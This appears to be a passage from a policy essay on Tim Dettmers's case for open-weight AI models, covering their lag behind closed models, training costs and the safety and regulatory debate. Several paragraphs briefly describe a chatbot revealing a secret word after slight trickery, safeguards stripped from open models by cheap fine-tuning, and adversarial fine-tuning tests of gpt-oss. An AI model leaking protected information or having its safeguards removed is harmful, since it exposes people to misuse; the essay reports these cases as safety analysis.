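| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

These figures show no clear trend toward open models catching up or falling further behind. They also slightly understate how far behind open models are, because the lag grows every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. On the later date it scored 337, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was then 177 days behind.

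The lag is often longer for particular skills. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven for visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the British government's AI institute had estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity in August. Open models have led in a few areas. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 entered in first place in a ranking of website code based on developers' blind votes. But when models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

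Open models are therefore strong competitors a few months behind the leaders. They are doing much better than Dettmers expected when he announced their end, but they have not yet achieved the victory he predicted. A three-month delay hardly matters to many buyers, though it might matter to a company whose rivals use the newest coding agent.

Dettmers thinks open models can pass the frontier first on private code, and this is the subject of his most specific forecast. In January 2026 he wrote that he "would not be surprised" if academic labs matched frontier coding agents on private code by the end of the year. Testing this would require giving a specialized model and a current frontier agent the same tasks from a codebase that neither had seen in its original training. The nearest evidence is BTL-3, a coding adapter trained on top of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Raschka, in *A Few Notable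 Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026), describes its benchmark performance as really strong and takes it as a sign that LoRA adapters are still useful. This supports Dettmers's method, but benchmark scores cannot settle a claim about private code. Frontier agents also improved a lot during the year, so an academic lab that matched January's agents would still be behind the best.

### Who pays for the models, and who gains from efficiency

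Dettmers's methods start from a model that somebody else has paid to train. SERA's student model came from Alibaba and its teacher models from Z.ai. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5. Dettmers's team began SERA with 32 GPUs. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a good rate for a data-centre GPU, they would need about 14 years to perform that many operations.

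This gives some support to his view that smaller companies can reach the frontier without the largest budgets. By Epoch's rough estimate, GPT-5 took eleven times as much computing as Kimi K2.5, which scored only 1.8 points lower about six months later. But a company with a small budget by OpenAI's standards is still far richer than a university, and it can change its mind about releasing open weights. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API in the spring of 2026. In July, just after China's president, Xi Jinping, had committed to open source as a strategy, Alibaba announced that its next big model would have open weights, as Interconnects discussed that month.

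If companies stopped releasing open models, researchers could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind each month. The supply looks healthy at the moment, with Amazon joining in December, but it depends on the business plans of a few companies and, increasingly, on Chinese policy. Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten were Chinese.

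Cheaper methods also help the companies with the most computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient AI training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developer, can reach a higher level with the same budget.

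Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points each time its developer spends ten times as much. A university spends $100,000 and reaches 50 points, and a lab spends $1 billion and reaches 90. Then someone discovers a method that makes training ten times cheaper. With the same budget, the university now reaches 60 points, which used to cost $1 million (the access effect). The lab reaches 100, which used to cost $10 billion (the performance effect). Both have gained 10 points, so the gap between them is still 40.

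Whether this defeats Dettmers's case depends on what people need. If a useful task requires 60 points, the university can now do it, and the lab's extra 40 points do not matter for that task. This "good enough" argument is sound for tasks with a fixed standard, but weaker where people compete, as in research or software, because the standard there rises as the leader improves.

Some efficiency methods favour small users more than the example suggests. QLoRA matters most to someone with a single GPU, since a lab with thousands can fine-tune without it. Other methods spread to everyone. Dettmers writes that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs incorporated all the findings of his work on k-bit inference. Large data centres use these chips as well as smaller users, so his research has also made the labs' own models cheaper to run.

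His working habits are a further reason for doubt. In January 2026 he relied mainly on Claude Code, a closed product, for his daily work, though he is better able than almost anyone to set up an open alternative. He credited agents with making his first year as a professor feel easy. This does not refute his forecast, since he could use the best tool available and still expect a different one to replace it, and SERA itself can run inside Claude Code.

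Dettmers made a similar choice for his students. In about two hours, he built a tool that gave them what he calls frontier capabilities at 1% of the usual API price. The tool used a provider he does not name, which may well have been serving an open model. When he then asked the students whether they needed GPUs for their projects, they said no.

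## What wider access means for safety

Dettmers has said far more about who should be able to use AI than about the harm people might do with it. His most direct statement on harm is a short passage in the QLoRA paper of May 2023, which calls fine-tuning "a dual-use technology that can be abused to cause harm." Dettmers and his colleagues still defended wider access. They argued that language models were quickly becoming ubiquitous, and that equal access would allow better and more independent analysis than leaving the models with large corporations that do not release them for auditing. They expected the overall effect to be "broadly positive".

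This is a reasonable argument about scrutiny, but Dettmers and colleagues did not estimate how much harm cheap fine-tuning might do, so they could not weigh that harm against the benefit. They also called their safety testing limited. They ran one standard test of social bias, on which the largest Guanaco chatbot averaged 43.5 and the LLaMA model it was built on averaged 66.6 (lower is better). In an informal trial, they told Guanaco to keep a word secret, and it revealed the word after what they called "a tiny amount of trickery".

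In the 2023 Manifold interview, Dettmers described his research on training large models over ordinary internet connections. He said one could imagine training a model like GPT-4 this way with enough participants, though he thought getting enough people to take part was the main obstacle. He added that some people in AI safety find this scary, and called it "sort of a double edged sword," but did not say what should be done about it. A year later he told Interconnects that most people would say social media had not been entirely positive, and that AI would probably have good and bad parts too. He did not argue for or against restricting open weights in either interview.

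### Superintelligence as "a fantasy"

Dettmers has been much blunter about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a danger that worries many AI safety researchers. In his December 2025 post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he called it "a fantasy". He argues that equal steps of improvement need exponentially growing resources, and that this would be as true for an AI redesigning itself as it is for human designers. He also argues that GPUs have nearly stopped getting better, so he expects such an AI to fill gaps in what machines can do rather than set off runaway self-improvement.

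Dettmers has held similar views for years. In forum comments as a doctoral student, he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as human-level intelligence, was physically impossible on classical computers. He considered a further hundredfold gain in capability realistic and anything beyond it wishful thinking. In the 2025 post, he also calls the idea of runaway self-improvement harmful to the field and blames the effective altruist and rationalist movements for amplifying bad ideas about AI.

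Dan Fu, who teaches at UC San Diego and leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply within about a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their GPUs could perform, and that running a model often uses less than 10%. Fu also points out that the models available at the time were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect what the newest clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs could produce.

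Better use of existing chips would not get around diminishing returns for long. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% is a fivefold gain, which yields about 0.7 of a step if every tenfold increase in computing yields one equal step of improvement. But newer chips and larger clusters would multiply that gain, and Fu is arguing only that AGI can happen, which does not require runaway improvement. When Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they disagreed about hardware but came to agree that AI's impact comes from usefulness and adoption.

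A more awkward problem is Dettmers's own warning to the frontier labs that a small company might build the best model without their hardware, through better research and software. If human ideas can do that, it is hard to see why a very capable AI's ideas could not. He answers that the transformer is already close to physically optimal, but then the small companies would be stuck too. Diminishing returns also limit how fast AI improves, but it could still pass human ability slowly. So far, OpenAI's progress has not slowed in the way he expected.

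Dettmers's arguments would support a defence of open weights, though he does not offer them as one. Some people want restrictions because a superintelligent system might act against humanity, and nobody could correct or withdraw it once its weights were public. If superintelligence is impossible, this particular disaster cannot happen. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* reports similar scepticism from the White House official Sriram Krishnan, who wrote that AGI any time soon had been "disproven". The essay objects that people who make this argument often defend the claim that AGI won't arrive in the next few years, then plan as if it were decades away.

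The risk of people misusing AI does not depend on whether it can improve itself. A criminal only needs a model that is better than he is at breaking into computers. A plateau in AI capabilities might even make misuse harder to handle. Closed models are currently a few months ahead of open ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare with better tools than attackers have. If the best models stopped improving, open models would catch up and defenders would lose that advantage, although the threat would also stop growing.

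### What nobody can take back

Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred others have signed an open letter supporting open weights, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic did not sign. It said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but Alexander writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

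The benefits of wider access are close to the ones Dettmers cares about. In its 2024 report on open models, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed wider participation in research, less market control by a few large developers, and the ability to use a model without sharing data. In his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai fears that restricting AI in the name of safety would concentrate power, and notes that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subservience. He also thinks broad participation would make AI safer, because more people with different expertise could find and counter threats, as they have in cybersecurity.

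The most serious objection is that releasing a model's weights is permanent. A company can correct or withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. Even some longtime supporters of openness find this troubling. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, Lessig, the founder of Creative Commons, compared an open-weight model to a bomb given away for free with no sure way to defuse it.

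One answer is to delay some releases. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that if a model's risks are extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, its developer should not open-source it, "at least not initially", and should look for other ways to share it. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* proposes a required disclosure period if open models look likely to catch up with closed ones. Defenders would use the model first, perhaps through an API, and the developer would release the weights after a fixed time, so that officials and special interests could not prolong the delay. This keeps most of the benefits of openness, but it helps only against threats that defenders can counter in that time. A few months is enough to patch software, but not to protect a population against a new disease.

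Alexander expects open weights to prove unsustainable, but he would wait, because he thinks governments will react to a smaller disaster before a much larger one happens. He expects criminals to hack more companies and the public to demand action. He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. These have mostly failed, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of incidents by non-state groups is zero. He expects a warning because AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. He concedes that attempts are rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no attack in between to serve as a warning.

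Another gap in his argument is that a ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but leave the model that caused it on people's computers. Governments could stop hosting companies from offering it, which would limit access to the largest models because few people can run them at home. But compression work like Dettmers's makes such models easier to run for everyone, including people who want to misuse them. He has not discussed this consequence in the writings and interviews described here.

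### Privacy and monitoring

Opponents also object that nobody can monitor how people use a downloaded model, whereas a company that runs a closed model can look for signs of crime, refuse requests and close accounts. But this lack of monitoring is also why Dettmers recommends open weights to businesses with private code. A rule that ended it would end their privacy too.

Supporters can reply that criminals get around the controls on closed models too. In November 2026 CyberScoop reported, in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models, presumably closed ones, since anyone can download an open one. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and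 more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Criminals evidently find open models useful, but the article does not show how many of their attacks would have failed without them.

### How much a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to assess marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and other existing tools. An analyst names a specific threat, then examines how serious it is without open models, what defences exist, what evidence there is that the open model adds to the threat, and how easily defences could adapt. The analyst also states the assumptions behind the assessment. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier studies, they found too little evidence to judge the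 marginal risk for many kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

OpenAI made such a comparison in 2025 before it released gpt-oss. Its researchers acted as attackers might, training the model further to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared it with open and closed models on tests of dangerous skills. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with existing open models, it may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

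The result supports the release, but the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks because OpenAI could refuse dangerous requests to o3, so criminals could not freely use all its capabilities. Other open models are the better baseline. The study also has the advantage of testing a model as an attacker might modify it, whereas an ordinary safety test covers only the version its developer released.

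Marginal risk has its own weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten models could each add little enough danger to pass the test, but add a lot together. Efficiency methods raise the same problem. *AQLoRA* (2026), which speeds up fine-tuning on older and smaller GPUs, includes an impact statement much like QLoRA's. It acknowledges that cheaper fine-tuning also makes harmful adaptation cheaper, but identifies no risk beyond those of efficient fine-tuning in general. That may well be true of each new method, even as the methods together keep lowering the cost of fine-tuning.

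### Safeguards that last

Cheap fine-tuning also makes a model's safeguards easier to remove. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that people can override an open model's safeguards with little expertise or money, and that thousands of versions with the safeguards removed are already on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A developer who only trains a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore cannot count on it to keep refusing them after release.

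A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after the main training, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

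This is good evidence that open models can be made harder to alter, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because writing secure software requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it. And resistance to a given amount of training offers less protection as training gets cheaper. Dettmers and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a phone could fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens a night. At that rate, 300 million tokens would take one phone 100 nights, and a GPU much less time.

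*Deep Ignorance* also supports the QLoRA paper's case for independent analysis. The team had to control the training data and alter the weights, and an ordinary API allows neither. Outside researchers can test how a closed model responds to dangerous questions, but they cannot find out how well its safeguards would work if someone stole the weights.

### Rules based on computing

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares safety practices in the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom and finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes a tiered system in which a developer may release more of a model as risk assessments show that doing so is safe.

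American policy has mostly favoured openness. The 2024 NTIA report recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict open weights for now, and R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI* called it "mostly very welcoming". The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan also encouraged open models. Alexander writes that some parts of the administration have since turned against them because the best ones are Chinese, but have not asked for a full ban.

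The EU's AI Act exempts a developer of a general-purpose model from some documentation duties if it publishes the model's weights under a free and open-source licence, with information about the model's design and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce serious dangers. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models to this category.

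Efficiency makes such a threshold less reliable. If a model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a method that produces an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing brings the total down to 2 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold, without making the model any less dangerous. Some strong models are already below the threshold. Training Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5's score, took only 58% of the threshold amount by Epoch AI's estimate.

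Fine-tuning is even harder to catch by counting operations. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. SERA's main model took about 40 GPU-days to train, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations at 400 trillion a second. Alibaba trained Qwen 3, the model underneath, on 36 trillion tokens. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 32-billion-parameter version took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is more than 1,600 times what SERA used. Yet SERA's training doubled the model's score on a test of real programming work, and a harmful modification could take just as little computing.

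QLoRA saves memory but does not reduce the number of operations, so it has little effect on where a model falls relative to the compute threshold. It causes a different problem for regulators because it lets people fine-tune a large model on one GPU at home, where there is no data centre to inspect. Dettmers's research on training over the internet could eventually make pretraining possible outside data centres too, if enough people joined in.

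Regulators could instead judge models by what they can do, as *Beyond the Binary* proposes, or regulate high-risk uses, which Howard prefers. Rules on use avoid restricting researchers and hobbyists, but they do little to stop a criminal who already intends to break the law. Capability tests can identify a dangerous model even if it was cheap to train, provided the testers also try to find out what other people could modify it to do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.
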